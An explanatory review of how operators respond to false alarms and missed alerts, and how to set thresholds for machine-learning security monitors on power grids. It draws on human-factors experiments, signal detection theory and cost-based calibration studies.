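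For alarms that nobody can check, Manzey and colleagues recommend automating the response if precision can exceed 50 per cent, because people would act on nearly every alarm anyway. If precision is lower and misses are much worse than false alarms, they recommend requiring people to act on every alarm, as airline pilots must with collision warnings. The advice on automation seems too simple for a power grid, where an automatic response to a false alarm could disconnect customers.

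### What changes when people can check

In the second experiment, 80 students could check an alarm by opening an image of the container, which always showed its true condition. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Being able to check nearly eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Even when only 10 per cent of alarms were correct, students checked most alarms, and nobody ignored more than 90 per cent.

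As a result, students made better decisions when the alarms were less precise. They handled 98 per cent of alarms correctly when precision was 10 per cent, but only 82 per cent when it was 70 per cent, because they often acted on the more precise alarms without checking. Checking the alarms left them less time for other work. When half the alarms or fewer were correct, students placed about 61 orders per round, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

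Manzey and colleagues had expected students to make few checks when an alarm was 90 per cent likely to be true or 90 per cent likely to be false, since students could be equally sure in both cases. But students accepted a 10 per cent risk of reworking a sound product and not a 10 per cent risk of passing a faulty one, although they lost two points for either mistake. They may have considered a miss worse in a chemical plant, or may simply have preferred acting to doing nothing.

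The third experiment, with 60 students, added a second measurement to each check, which then took about 14 seconds. Students checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same. The fourth, with another 60 students, added a third task, which was to open and close coolant valves in a fixed order. This brought back the cry-wolf effect. Students ignored most alarms at a precision of 10 per cent, although they still checked most of them at 30 per cent.

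| Experiment | Students | Could they check? | Usual response when 10% of alarms were correct | Usual response when 90% were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | Ignore | Act |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | Check | Act without checking |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | Check | Act without checking |
| 4 | 60 | Yes, but with a third task to do | Ignore | Act without checking |

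In a control room, the equivalent check would be a full simulation of the contingency the monitor has flagged, which is much faster than simulating the whole list. The experiments suggest that operators would use this check even if most alerts were false, provided they had time. The fourth experiment is the most worrying for grids, because operators are likely to be busiest during a storm or after a fault, when an alert is also most likely to be justified. A simulation is a weaker check than the one the students had, since it would repeat any simulator mistakes the monitor has learned.

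### Misses and complacency

*Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) studied alarms that missed some failures but never gave a false alarm. Sixty-five engineering students flew a simulated aircraft for three 10-minute rounds. They kept a moving cursor on target, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges, which showed 16 failures per round. One group had no alarm, and the other four had alarms that flagged 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 failures.

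The table gives the results. The third column is calculated from the published averages, assuming that students dealt with every failure the alarm flagged.

| Failures flagged by the alarm | Failures detected by student and alarm together | Unflagged failures that students found | Students' estimate of the alarm's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73% | 73% | – |
| 68.75% | 91% | 70% | 67% |
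| 75% | 92% | 70% | 72% |
| 87.5% | 93% | 46% | 80% |
| 93.75% | 96% | 33% | 87% |

Every alarm helped, and the differences between the four were not statistically significant. The better alarms missed fewer failures, but students apparently found a smaller share of the failures those alarms missed. This is automation complacency, in which people watch less carefully when the automation seems reliable. The figure of 33 per cent for the best alarm is uncertain because that alarm missed only three failures per student.

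Eye tracking showed that the students with the two best alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges. Those with the worst alarm looked at the gauges more as the rounds went on, until they watched them as much as the students without an alarm did. Their performance on the cursor task fell over the same period, while the other groups improved. They still detected more failures than the students without an alarm.

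People may become more complacent when alarms almost never miss. Onnasch and colleagues describe an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, published in 2007, with automation that was 87, 98 or 99.7 per cent reliable. The more reliable it was, the fewer of its misses people noticed, and this did not improve over three sessions of about 100 minutes each. The evidence is mixed, since other studies found that people adjusted their monitoring almost ideally. The risk still matters for a learned monitor, which could be quiet and correct for months before the grid entered a state unlike any in its training data.

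### Whether the two effects are separate

If Meyer's theory were strictly true, design would be simpler because designers could treat false alarms as a problem of compliance alone. The experiments partly support it. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students relied on the green light almost completely as long as at least 86 per cent of green lights were correct, even though the share of false alarms varied widely. In the study by Onnasch and colleagues, students with miss-prone alarms changed how much they watched the gauges mainly while no alarm was on.

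*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation that combines a meta-analysis with new experiments, also found that people adapted to alarms and silences independently. They complied with alarms more as precision rose and relied on silence more as it became more trustworthy. They also cross-checked less as the automation improved. They seemed to adjust their checking more in response to errors in silence than to errors in alarms, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

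In other studies, false alarms affected reliance as well as compliance. Manzey and colleagues cite three, from 2007, 2009 and 2013, the last with Meyer as an author. One plausible explanation is that people see an obvious false alarm as a sign that the whole system is poor. The experiments by Manzey and colleagues could not settle whether false alarms affect reliance, because they varied only how common faults were, so each increase in precision came with a fall in the share of green lights that were correct. The safest assumption for a designer is that false alarms mainly reduce compliance but may also make operators less willing to trust that the grid is stable when the monitor is silent.

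Small changes in the number of misses can also matter. In the second experiment, when people could check, lowering the share of correct green lights from 98 to 93 per cent raised the share of green lights they checked from almost none to about 40 per cent. With the third task added, they checked only about 9 per cent after the same change. So the extra workload made people rely more on green lights, as well as ignore more of the least precise alarms.

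### When an alarm is worse than none

An unreliable alarm could do more harm than good, because people spend effort on its mistakes. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that people did worse with an automated aid than without one when the aid was less than about 70 per cent reliable (95 per cent confidence interval 65 to 75).

This figure became an influential rule of thumb, but later work makes it look less certain. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis more formally for the US aviation regulator, using 12 studies, and put the break-even point at 65 per cent, with a confidence interval from 39 to 72. Onnasch and colleagues then tested an alarm just below the 70 per cent limit and found that it still improved the detection of failures. It did not make performance on the other tasks worse than having no alarm,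 but it saved no attention. Their result does not directly refute the rule, because their percentages referred only to the share of failures flagged, whereas the pooled studies also included false alarms.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, note that people may continue to depend on automation that is less than about 75 per cent reliable, even if they would do better to ignore it. Operators' continued use of a monitor is therefore weak evidence that it helps them.

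For power grids, the larger problem is how to define "reliable". Rein and colleagues defined it as the share of all judgements that are correct, which depends on how many easy cases one counts. They applied their estimate to a tool that warns air traffic controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool's reliability was above the whole confidence interval when they included many pairs of aircraft that were never in danger, but below it when they gave the tool no credit for such pairs.

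The example grid monitor from the first section has the same problem. It would easily pass a 70 per cent test, although most of its alerts are false. Precision would be a more useful measure for operators, but Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between precision and the benefit of automation. Designers therefore have no experimentally established minimum for the share of alerts that must be correct.

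### How people judge an alarm

People respond to an alarm's perceived reliability, which can differ from its true reliability. In a study by Onnasch and colleagues, students received no exact reliability figures and no feedback on failures they had missed. They still estimated the reliability of the two less reliable alarms quite accurately, but underestimated that of the two more reliable ones by about 7 percentage points.

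Wiczorek and Manzey (2010), in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, examined whether people's estimates of how often an alarm is correct predict their behaviour better than their trust in it does. After the practice round, 56 students made these estimates. They guessed too low when the alarm was correct 70 or 90 per cent of the time, and too high when it was correct 10 per cent of the time. They also rated their trust in the alarms before the round that the researchers analysed.

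How often students acted on alarms correlated more strongly with perceived precision (0.65) than with trust (0.35). The researchers found no sign that perceived precision affected the students' responses by changing their trust. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were correct, and higher when only 10 per cent were. The students seem to have based their trust ratings on how predictable the alarm was, which would explain why they gave a higher rating to one that was nearly always wrong.

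The students match those in the first 2014 experiment in number, sex and average age, so this is probably another analysis of the same people and not independent support. Wiczorek and Manzey also measured trust with a single scale, in a setting where nobody could check an alarm, and they cite other studies that found a close link between trust and response. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a grid monitor by asking operators whether they trust it. It would be more informative to ask them what share of its alerts they think are correct and compare their answers with the true share.

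Grid operators have much less evidence than the students for estimating how reliable alerts are, because they seldom learn which ones were justified. The students went through 100 containers in about a quarter of an hour and heard a buzzer after each mistake. An operator who receives two alerts a week would need almost a year to see 100. Operators' estimates may therefore depend on a few memorable cases, unless engineers report the results of later simulations to the control room.

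### How responses change with repeated exposure

A half-hour experiment cannot show how operators will treat a monitor after a year. By then they may have learned when it is wrong, become too dependent on it or begun to ignore it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithms that advise people, most of them in medicine, and finds that only 51 dealt with such changes.

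They propose measuring several effects that a simple comparison would mix together. Suppose that, six months into a trial, grid operators respond correctly to the following shares of insecure states:

- 70 per cent if they have never had the monitor
- 85 per cent if they are using it for the first time
- 75 per cent if they have had it for all six months
- 65 per cent if they had it until now and have just lost it

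The immediate effect of the monitor is then a gain of 15 percentage points. Habituation, the difference between long-term and first-time users, is a loss of 10 points. The global effect is therefore a gain of 5 points, which is all that comparing long-term users with non-users would show. Operators who lost the monitor do 5 points worse than those who never had it, which suggests their own skills have declined. This matters in a control room because a monitor can fail or lose its data.

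Many trials randomize, case by case, whether people see the advice. Wang and Baiocchi prove that this generally gives a biased estimate if earlier advice affects later decisions. An operator who has seen hundreds of alerts is still affected by them when the next one is hidden. Wang and Baiocchi's alternative design assigns some people to have the advice throughout, some never to have it, and others to gain or lose it at staggered times. Their work is based on mathematics, simulations and a review of trials, so it offers no new evidence on which way earlier advice shifts later decisions. The design also needs many participants, which a single control room may not have.

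### Predicting a correct response from behaviour

Control rooms already log when operators acknowledge alarms, open displays and change settings. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether such records can predict who will handle an alarm correctly. Its 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering and some staff, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. They were therefore closer to real process operators than the participants in the other experiments, but their average age was 25 and most had little experience.

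Each participant faced three faults of increasing difficulty, the last of which set off a flood of alarms. The best model, a type of Bayesian network, correctly classified about 90 per cent of outcomes as success or failure. That accuracy is less impressive given that always predicting success would have been right about 72 per cent of the time. The model was also given which fault the participant was facing, and nearly everyone succeeded with the easiest fault while fewer than half did with the hardest.

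The number of alarms was the strongest predictor, followed by the type of fault. But the number of alarms partly depends on what the participant did, since a poor response lets the fault spread and set off more alarms. The model also used totals from the whole scenario, so the results do not show how early it could have warned of a failure.

How quickly participants first took manual control did not help predict success in either final model, so a quick reaction to an alert is not good evidence that the reaction was correct. When Amazu and colleagues added questionnaire answers, participants' own ratings of how well they understood the situation became a strong predictor, and the number of alarms dropped out of the model. An operator's understanding may therefore matter more than the number of alarms, but it is hard to measure with a questionnaire during an emergency.

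The experiment also tested an AI assistant that identified the fault and suggested steps. It made participants faster with the two easier faults. With the hardest fault, it did not significantly reduce errors compared with the same on-screen procedures alone, but with about 20 people in each group, a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. Prioritizing the alarms did reduce errors during the alarm flood.

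## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed instabilities

If designers set the threshold so that weak signs of danger trigger an alert, the monitor misses fewer insecure states but raises more false alarms. Suppose the example monitor from the first section, with its recall of 95 per cent and false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, assesses the grid every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If 1 per cent of states are insecure, the average day looks like this:

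- Of 2.9 insecure states, the monitor flags 2.7.
- Of 285.1 secure states, it flags 14.3.

The operator receives about 17 alerts, of which fewer than three are justified, so precision is about 16 per cent.

Most days would be worse than this average, because insecure states cluster. One per cent of a month is about 86 five-minute states, or seven hours. If those states all fell on two afternoons, the monitor would raise an alert at nearly every assessment in those seven hours. On each of the other 28 days, it would raise about 14 alerts, all false.

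### How common insecure states are

The share of states that are insecure depends partly on the definition. *Archive coverage constrains abstaining retrieval for transient stability screening* (Cerar, Sodin and colleagues, 2026) analysed simulated faults for 4,393 recorded states of the Slovenian grid. It counted a state as insecure if its shortest critical clearing time (CCT) was below a chosen limit. No state was insecure at a limit of 100 milliseconds, 666 were at 150 and 2,740 were at 200. With the example's recall and false-alarm rate, a monitor's precision would be zero at 100 milliseconds, 77 per cent at 150 and 97 per cent at 200.

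Test data can be just as misleading. *Learning to Test* (2026) uses a benchmark on a 39-node grid in which about 42 per cent of cases are unstable. The example monitor would have a precision of 93 per cent there, compared with 16 per cent in the control room. Engineers should therefore take the recall and false-alarm rate from a test and recalculate precision for their own grid. This calculation requires the share of insecure states, which they may not know well. According to *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026), earlier probabilistic studies gave little attention to instabilities with a probability below 1 per cent.

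### What moving the threshold does

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes the trade-off between the two errors. In its simplest version, the scores of secure and insecure states form two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the monitor's sensitivity, d′. Moving the threshold changes the recall and the false-alarm rate but not d′. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the formula

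d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the example monitor, d′ is 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29. The table uses this value to calculate what the same monitor would do at other thresholds.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Justified alerts per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 16.8% | 2.9 | 47.8 | 6% |
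| 95% | 5.0% | 2.7 | 14.3 | 16% |
| 90% | 2.2% | 2.6 | 6.4 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.7% | 2.3 | 2.0 | 53% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 2.0 | 0.8 | 71% |

Raising recall from 95 to 99 per cent would catch one more insecure state about every nine days and add about 33 false alarms a day. Lowering recall from 95 to 80 per cent would miss one more insecure state every two or three days and remove 12 of the 14 daily false alarms. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so engineers should use test data to measure recall and the false-alarm rate at different thresholds. A plot of these two rates is called a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

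### A threshold based on costs

Weather forecasting has a simple rule for choosing a point on such a curve. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, which is worth taking when the probability of the bad weather is above 10 per cent. With a grid alert, it is uncertain both whether the state is insecure and whether the contingency will occur. Cremer and Strbac derive a threshold that takes both into account.

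Their monitor estimates the probability *s* that a state is secure against one particular contingency. Let *C1* be the cost of a miss, *C0* the cost of a false alarm and *p* the probability of the contingency. (In the first section, *p* stood for the share of insecure states.)

If the monitor calls the state secure, the mistake is costly only if the state is insecure and the contingency occurs. The expected cost is *C1* · *p* · (1 − *s*). If the monitor calls the state insecure, the operator takes an unnecessary precaution when the state is secure and the contingency does not occur. The expected cost is then *C0* · (1 − *p*) · *s*. The monitor should call the state secure only if the first cost is lower than the second, which is the case when

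*s* > *z*, where *z* = *C1* · *p* / (*C1* · *p* + *C0* · (1 − *p*)).

Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm. If the contingency has a probability of 0.001, *z* is about 0.50, so the monitor raises an alert when the state is more likely to be insecure than secure. If a storm raises the probability to 0.01, *z* rises to 0.91, and a 10 per cent chance that the state is insecure is enough for an alert. It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when a line fault is more likely, but operators then get more alerts, with lower precision, when they are already busy.

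Many models use a fixed threshold of 0.5 instead. One such model, from *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026), detected 97.5 per cent of unstable events on one test grid and 89.5 per cent on another. Under Cremer and Strbac's rule, 0.5 is correct only when *C1* · *p* equals *C0* · (1 − *p*).

### Turning scores into probabilities

The rule needs a probability, but most classifiers produce a score that only resembles one. Cremer and Strbac use AdaBoost, which builds small decision trees in sequence, as XGBoost does. They use 100 trees with a single test each. The score is the weighted share of trees that classify a state as secure, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80 per cent of states with that score are secure.

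Platt calibration corrects this by passing the score through an S-shaped curve,

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(*a* · score + *b*)),

and choosing *a* and *b* to fit a separate set of labelled states. With *a* = −10 and *b* = 5, for instance, a score of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.73, and a score of 0.8 becomes 0.95. Tindemans and Cremer (2019), in *The Machine Learning Approach to Dynamic Security Assessment*, explain the aim with an example: of all the states to which a calibrated monitor gives a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent should turn out to be stable.

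Cremer and Strbac tested this on a standard six-node grid, using 875 states for calibration. They sorted the test states by estimated probability, split them into equal groups and compared each group's average estimate with the share of its states that were actually secure. The mean squared gap fell from 0.077 to 0.003 on average over ten runs, so the typical gap fell from about 28 percentage points to 5.

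An error of 5 percentage points may still be too large for a real grid, because in the storm example the monitor has to tell a 5 per cent chance of insecurity from a 10 per cent chance. The test also used a fault for which 48 per cent of states were insecure. If only 1 per cent were insecure, a calibration set of 875 states would contain only about nine insecure ones.

Designers also have to calibrate the monitor on a realistic mix of states. Suppose they train it on equal numbers of secure and insecure states, and it gives a state a 90 per cent chance of being insecure, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 per cent of states are insecure in operation, they have to divide those odds by 99, which leaves a chance of about 8 per cent.

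Designers can also choose a threshold without calibrated probabilities. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a study of alarms for business processes, tests thresholds on past cases not used for training and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. This method needs enough insecure cases to compare the thresholds. CAWCR, an Australian centre for weather and climate research, cautions that a threshold chosen from past forecasts may be less useful in future if conditions vary or the sample was too small.

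### What the rule counts as a cost

The rule of Cremer and Strbac charges nothing for a precaution in an insecure state if the contingency never occurs. In practice the operator would still have paid for a redispatch. If every precaution costs *C0*, whatever happens next, an alert is worthwhile only when

*p* · (1 − *s*) > *C0* / *C1*,

which is the weather rule again. The table compares the two versions for a miss that costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm.

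| Probability of the contingency | Chance of insecurity needed for an alert (Cremer and Strbac) | Chance needed if every precaution costs *C0* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 91% | No alert |
| 0.001 | 50% | No alert |
| 0.002 | 33% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 9% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 2% | 2% |

The two versions give nearly the same results in a storm, but in calm weather one may raise an alert when the other does not. One argument for leaving out the cost of redispatch is that the N-1 criterion obliges operators to restore security anyway, so they would have to pay for it even with a perfect monitor. But N-1 ignores how likely each listed contingency is, so an operator who follows it strictly has no reason to include *p* in the threshold. A rule that includes *p* but leaves out the cost of redispatch is therefore a compromise between N-1 and a full comparison of costs and benefits.

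The probability and the costs must also refer to the same period. A fault that happens once a year on average has a chance of about 1 in 8,800 of happening in a given hour and 1 in 105,000 in a given five minutes. If an hour's redispatch costs 12 times as much as five minutes of it, the changes in probability and cost cancel out and *z* stays almost the same. They don't cancel out if most of the cost comes from starting up a power station, because that cost doesn't depend on the length of the period.

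The rule sets a separate threshold for each contingency, but the operator sees alerts for all of them. If the monitor covers 100 contingencies, each with a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent, and the errors are independent, about 9.5 per cent of secure states, or some 27 a day, will trigger at least one false alarm.

Finally, the rule assumes that the precaution works. Tindemans and Cremer report a decision tree that misclassified fewer than 10 per cent of states but had a control error of more than 90 per cent when used to choose remedial actions. A monitor that detects insecure states well can therefore still be a poor guide to what the operator should do about them.

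### Results on a six-node grid and the French grid

Cremer and Strbac began with single decision trees. For one fault on the six-node grid, 11 per cent of states were insecure. The tree misclassified 0.9 per cent of all states, but it missed 5.4 per cent of the insecure ones and raised false alarms for 0.3 per cent of the secure ones. For another fault, with nearly equal numbers of secure and insecure states, the rates of missed instabilities and false alarms were almost the same.

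They then compared AdaBoost with and without calibration and the shifted threshold, across a range of cost ratios. Calibration combined with the shifted threshold reduced the expected cost of errors. Applying the same threshold to uncalibrated scores led to a high expected cost, especially when misses were assigned a much higher cost than false alarms. A designer who cannot calibrate the scores should therefore not use the formula.

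The French test used 5,000 states of the national transmission grid and 11 contingencies. Cremer and Strbac randomly drew contingency probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and costs that made a miss 500 to 10,000 times as costly as a false alarm. These values put *z* between about 0.005 and 0.50. (One of the four listed probabilities appears twice. If that is a misprint for 0.0005, which they use in a later test, *z* could reach 0.83.) The contingencies were so unlikely that the rule mostly made the monitor less likely to raise an alert than the usual threshold of 0.5 would, despite the higher cost of a miss.

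Both tests covered static security, such as overloaded lines, not stability after a fault. Cremer and Strbac also calculated the risk using the same cost assumptions as the rule, so their results do not show whether those assumptions are right.

### Using simulation where the risk is highest

A threshold classifies every state as stable or unstable, even when the monitor's prediction is very uncertain. Cremer and Strbac propose simulating the uncertain cases. For each combination of state and contingency, they choose the classification with the lower expected cost and treat that cost as the risk of relying on the monitor. They multiply this risk by the probability that the grid will be in that state, then run full simulations in descending order of the result until the computing time runs out.

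| Test | Combinations | Wrong verdicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-node grid, one contingency | 1,500 | 20 | Found all errors within 59 simulations |
| Six-node grid, two contingencies | 3,000 | Not stated | Found all errors within 104 simulations |
| French grid, 11 contingencies | 16,500 | 1,093 | Found half the errors within 2,215 simulations; halved the risk within 1,167 |

The French result is less impressive but more relevant. Simulating combinations at random would have taken about 8,250 runs to find half the errors. Cremer and Strbac report that each simulation of the French grid takes 57 seconds. At that rate, 1,167 runs would take more than 18 hours one after another, so an operator would need many computers working in parallel.

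Tindemans and Cremer overstate the result of the six-node test when they conclude that "zero-risk can be achieved". They knew the correct answers and could see that no errors were left after the 59th simulation, but an operator would not know when to stop. The ranking also depends on the monitor's probabilities, so an unsafe state that the monitor rates as very safe would be near the bottom of the list. Recognising such states is a separate problem that requires a way for the monitor to abstain.

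Cremer and Strbac also tested the method with wrong inputs. When the cost or probability of a single French contingency was 100 times too high or too low, the risk fell only slightly more slowly as simulations were added. When the costs or the probabilities of all 11 contingencies were ten times too high, the risk rose significantly, and it rose drastically when both were too high. The method still did better than a standard classifier.

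This follows from the formula. With a cost ratio of 1,000 and a probability of 0.0005, *z* is 0.33. If both inputs are ten times too high, *z* becomes 0.98, and the monitor raises an alert for any state with more than a 2 per cent chance of being insecure. Making the inputs ten times too low reduced the risk slightly. Wrong inputs should not reduce the risk if the monitor's probabilities are accurate, so those probabilities were probably imperfectly calibrated, or the reduction was due to chance.

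### Building the costs into training

Designers can also account for the costs of misses and false alarms during training, by giving insecure states more weight. If a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, this weighting is equivalent to including each insecure state three times in the training data, as Cremer and Strbac point out. The disadvantage is that changing the weights requires retraining the model, which together with calibration took more than seven minutes in their study, while a threshold can be changed at once when a storm arrives. Using both methods for the same cost difference would count it twice.

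Meghdadi, Tack and colleagues (2021), in *Versatile and Robust Transient Stability Assessment via Instance Transfer Learning*, tried 100 combinations of weights for misses and false alarms on a 39-node grid. They kept the combination with the fewest misses among those whose accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of the best. They also added training data concentrated on the area around the fault. For three of the four faults they studied, this reduced both misses and false alarms in their boosted-tree model. For the fourth, it raised the recall of unstable states from 96.2 to 97.4 per cent, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 5.9 to 7.3 per cent.

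On the example grid, that last change would catch one more insecure state a month and add about four false alarms a day. Meghdadi and colleagues considered the trade reasonable because overall accuracy hardly changed. But judging by their figures, about 59 per cent of the test states for this fault were unstable. If only 1 per cent had been unstable, the same change would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, far more than their limit of 0.2. Across all four faults, their best models had false-alarm rates of 7 to 12 per cent, which would mean 19 to 34 false alarms a day on the example grid.

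A very cautious threshold can suit purposes other than alerting operators. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) describes a model that checks whether disconnecting particular customers would leave a 14-node grid stable. It correctly identified 99 per cent of unstable cases but only 68 per cent of stable ones. Rejecting a safe option does little harm if other safe options remain. If the same model were used to alert operators, it would raise about 91 false alarms a day.

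### Choosing a model on several criteria

The threshold is only one of the choices that affect errors. In *Selecting decision trees for power system security assessment*, Bugaje, Cremer and colleagues (2021) chose between decision trees by considering accuracy, expected cost and readability together. They simulated 22 line faults for each of 12,000 states of a 68-node grid and trained trees of different depths for each fault.

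When Bugaje and colleagues selected decision trees by F1 score, which combines precision and recall, most of the winners were between five and nine levels deep. A nine-level tree had about 100 nodes, each a test or a classification, and scored 0.975, while a three-level tree had 15 nodes and scored 0.96. Few operators could follow the larger tree, and the gain in accuracy was small. Comparing ROC curves and tree sizes on the same plot let the researchers reduce the average tree from 54 nodes to 30, while accuracy fell only from 0.964 to 0.960.

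They then used cost curves, which show how expensive a model's errors would be under different assumptions. If *m* is the share of insecure states that the model misses and *f* its false-alarm rate, the cost on a scale from 0 to 1 is

*w* · *m* + (1 − *w*) · *f*.

The weight *w* is close to 1 when misses have a high cost or insecure states are common. Plotting each model's cost against *w* shows which model is best over a range of values, so engineers do not have to agree on a single cost ratio.

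Bugaje and colleagues compared a four-level and a five-level tree in this way, assuming that the estimated cost ratio could be wrong by 20 per cent in either direction. They preferred the smaller tree because its cost rose by 13 per cent when the estimate was too high, against 18 per cent for the larger one. But the larger tree had the lower cost in all three cases, at 0.024, 0.028 and 0.033 compared with 0.027, 0.031 and 0.035. A better reason to prefer the smaller tree is that people can read it. An error of 20 per cent is also very small compared with the tenfold errors that Cremer and Strbac tested, and the study set the cost of a miss at only twice that of a false alarm.

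The study's threshold formula mistakenly includes the share of insecure states, which a calibrated probability already reflects. If 10 per cent of states are insecure and a miss is twice as costly as a false alarm, the formula has the monitor call a state secure when its probability of being secure is above 0.18. A state with an 80 per cent chance of being insecure would therefore be called secure. The cost ratio alone gives a threshold of 0.67. Bugaje and colleagues report that misses fell when they shifted the threshold, so their software may not have followed the published formula.

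Even with the shifted threshold, misses rose as insecure states became rarer in the training data, so shifting the threshold did not make up for the lack of examples.

### Adding the operator

All these methods treat an alert as if it were an action. An insecure state becomes secure only if the monitor flags it *and* the operator responds, so

effective detection = recall × chance of a response.

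The next table applies this to the thresholds from the earlier table, using assumed rather than measured response rates. In the first case, operators have no time to check alerts and respond to a smaller share of them as precision falls. In the second, they can check quickly and respond to 95 per cent of alerts at every threshold. Experiments with students, described in the previous section, found both patterns.

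| Recall | Precision | Assumed response without checking | Effective detection without checking | Effective detection with quick checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 6% | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 95% | 16% | 70% | 67% | 90% |
| 90% | 29% | 85% | 77% | 86% |
| 80% | 53% | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| 70% | 71% | 95% | 67% | 67% |

Without checks, the most sensitive setting catches the fewest dangers. Raising recall from 90 to 99 per cent is worthwhile only if the response rate falls by less than a tenth of its value, and going from 95 to 99 allows a fall of only 4 per cent. With quick checks, the most sensitive setting is the best, but checking its 51 alerts a day at five minutes each would take more than four hours.

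A cost model from weather forecasting gives the same result. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith assume that people act on a warning with probability *q*. If *C* is the cost of precaution, *L* the loss and *p* the probability of the event, the expected cost is *qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL* with a warning and *pL* without one. The warning is worthwhile when *p* is above *C*/*L*, whatever the value of *q*. If the response rate is constant, a lower rate makes warnings less useful but does not change the best threshold. The threshold should be higher than *C*/*L* only if more false alarms make people respond less. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* presents a more recent framework that includes a penalty for the trust users lose after repeated false alarms.

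Some evidence also supports more sensitive alarms. In a simulated-cockpit study, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe found that alarms with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. They concluded that this justifies higher false-alarm rates, because misses have serious consequences. On the example grid, however, the setting with 95 per cent recall produces about 99 false alarms for every miss. The setting with 80 per cent recall is closer to the study's ratio of four to one.

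Operators may also notice dangers that the monitor misses, or reject false alarms using what they know. Meyer and Kuchar calculated how much a person and an alarm can achieve together if their information is independent. With sensitivities *d′H* for the person and *d′A* for the alarm, the best combined sensitivity is roughly

√(*d′H*² + *d′A*² − 0.3 · *d′H* · *d′A*).

If the operator and the monitor each have a sensitivity of 1, their combined sensitivity is about 1.3. If the operator has a sensitivity of 1 and the monitor 3.29, the combined sensitivity is also 3.29, so the operator's judgement adds almost nothing. The combination performs worse than the monitor alone if the operator trusts such a monitor too little, and worse than the operator alone if the operator trusts a weak monitor too much. A fresh simulation is therefore a better basis for rejecting an alert than the operator's general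 impression of the grid.

### Who should set the costs

Operators who can adjust the alert threshold may not set it well. Botzer, Meyer and colleagues tested this kind of decision in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*. In the first of two experiments, 72 engineering students set the threshold of an alarm for faulty products and could change it after every ten products. Their settings were not optimal, even though all of them knew the share of faulty products and the payoffs. Students who also saw how often an alarm or a silence would be correct came closest to the optimal setting.

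*The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (Meyer and Sheridan, 2017) gives two reasons why users often cannot find the right setting: they react strongly to false alarms, and they have trouble collecting the information they need. Both apply to grid operators, who deal with false alarms every day but may never see a missed instability lead to a blackout. If they controlled the threshold, they would probably set it so that the monitor alerted them too rarely.

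Customers bear most of the cost of a missed instability, so Cremer and Strbac recommend using the expected cost of an outage to customers. The grid company knows what redispatch costs, and operators know how much work an alert creates. It would make sense for the company to set the costs under its regulator's supervision, for engineers to calculate the threshold, and for operators to report when there are too many alerts to manage.

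European transmission operators are already preparing some of the necessary estimates. Their association, ENTSO-E (2023), explains that they must jointly develop a method for assessing the probability and impact of failures, to complement N-1. REGlobal's *Probabilistic risk assessment for European transmission system operators* gives 2027 as the target date. In its third progress report, ENTSO-E (2025) described advances in collecting data, assessing impact and testing probability calculations.

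The cost and likelihood of a blackout are hard to know, because the same fault might trip one generator or black out a country. This is a serious problem, but choosing a threshold without stating the costs does not avoid it, since every threshold implies a cost ratio. By Meyer and Kuchar's formula, the example setting with 95 per cent recall is best if leaving an insecure state alone costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. The implied ratio is about 930 for 99 per cent recall and 7 for 80 per cent.

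Engineers can translate these ratios into money. Suppose a false alarm costs 1,000 euros and the dangerous fault happens once a year on average. The setting with 95 per cent recall makes sense only if the resulting outage would cost at least about 10 billion euros. If a storm makes the fault 100 times as likely, that minimum falls to about 100 million euros. A company may not know the exact cost of an outage, but it can probably say which of these figures is closer.

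The threshold can also be based on the number of false alarms that operators can handle. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) takes this approach with a system that uses sound to warn drivers of hidden hazards. It sets a limit on false alarms, then catches as many hazards as possible within that limit. The limit should be in alerts per hour or day, because a low percentage can still mean many false alarms. In the driving system, allowing false alarms in 1 per cent of time windows produced an estimated 58 per hour, though this estimate is based on only about six minutes of hazard-free recordings.

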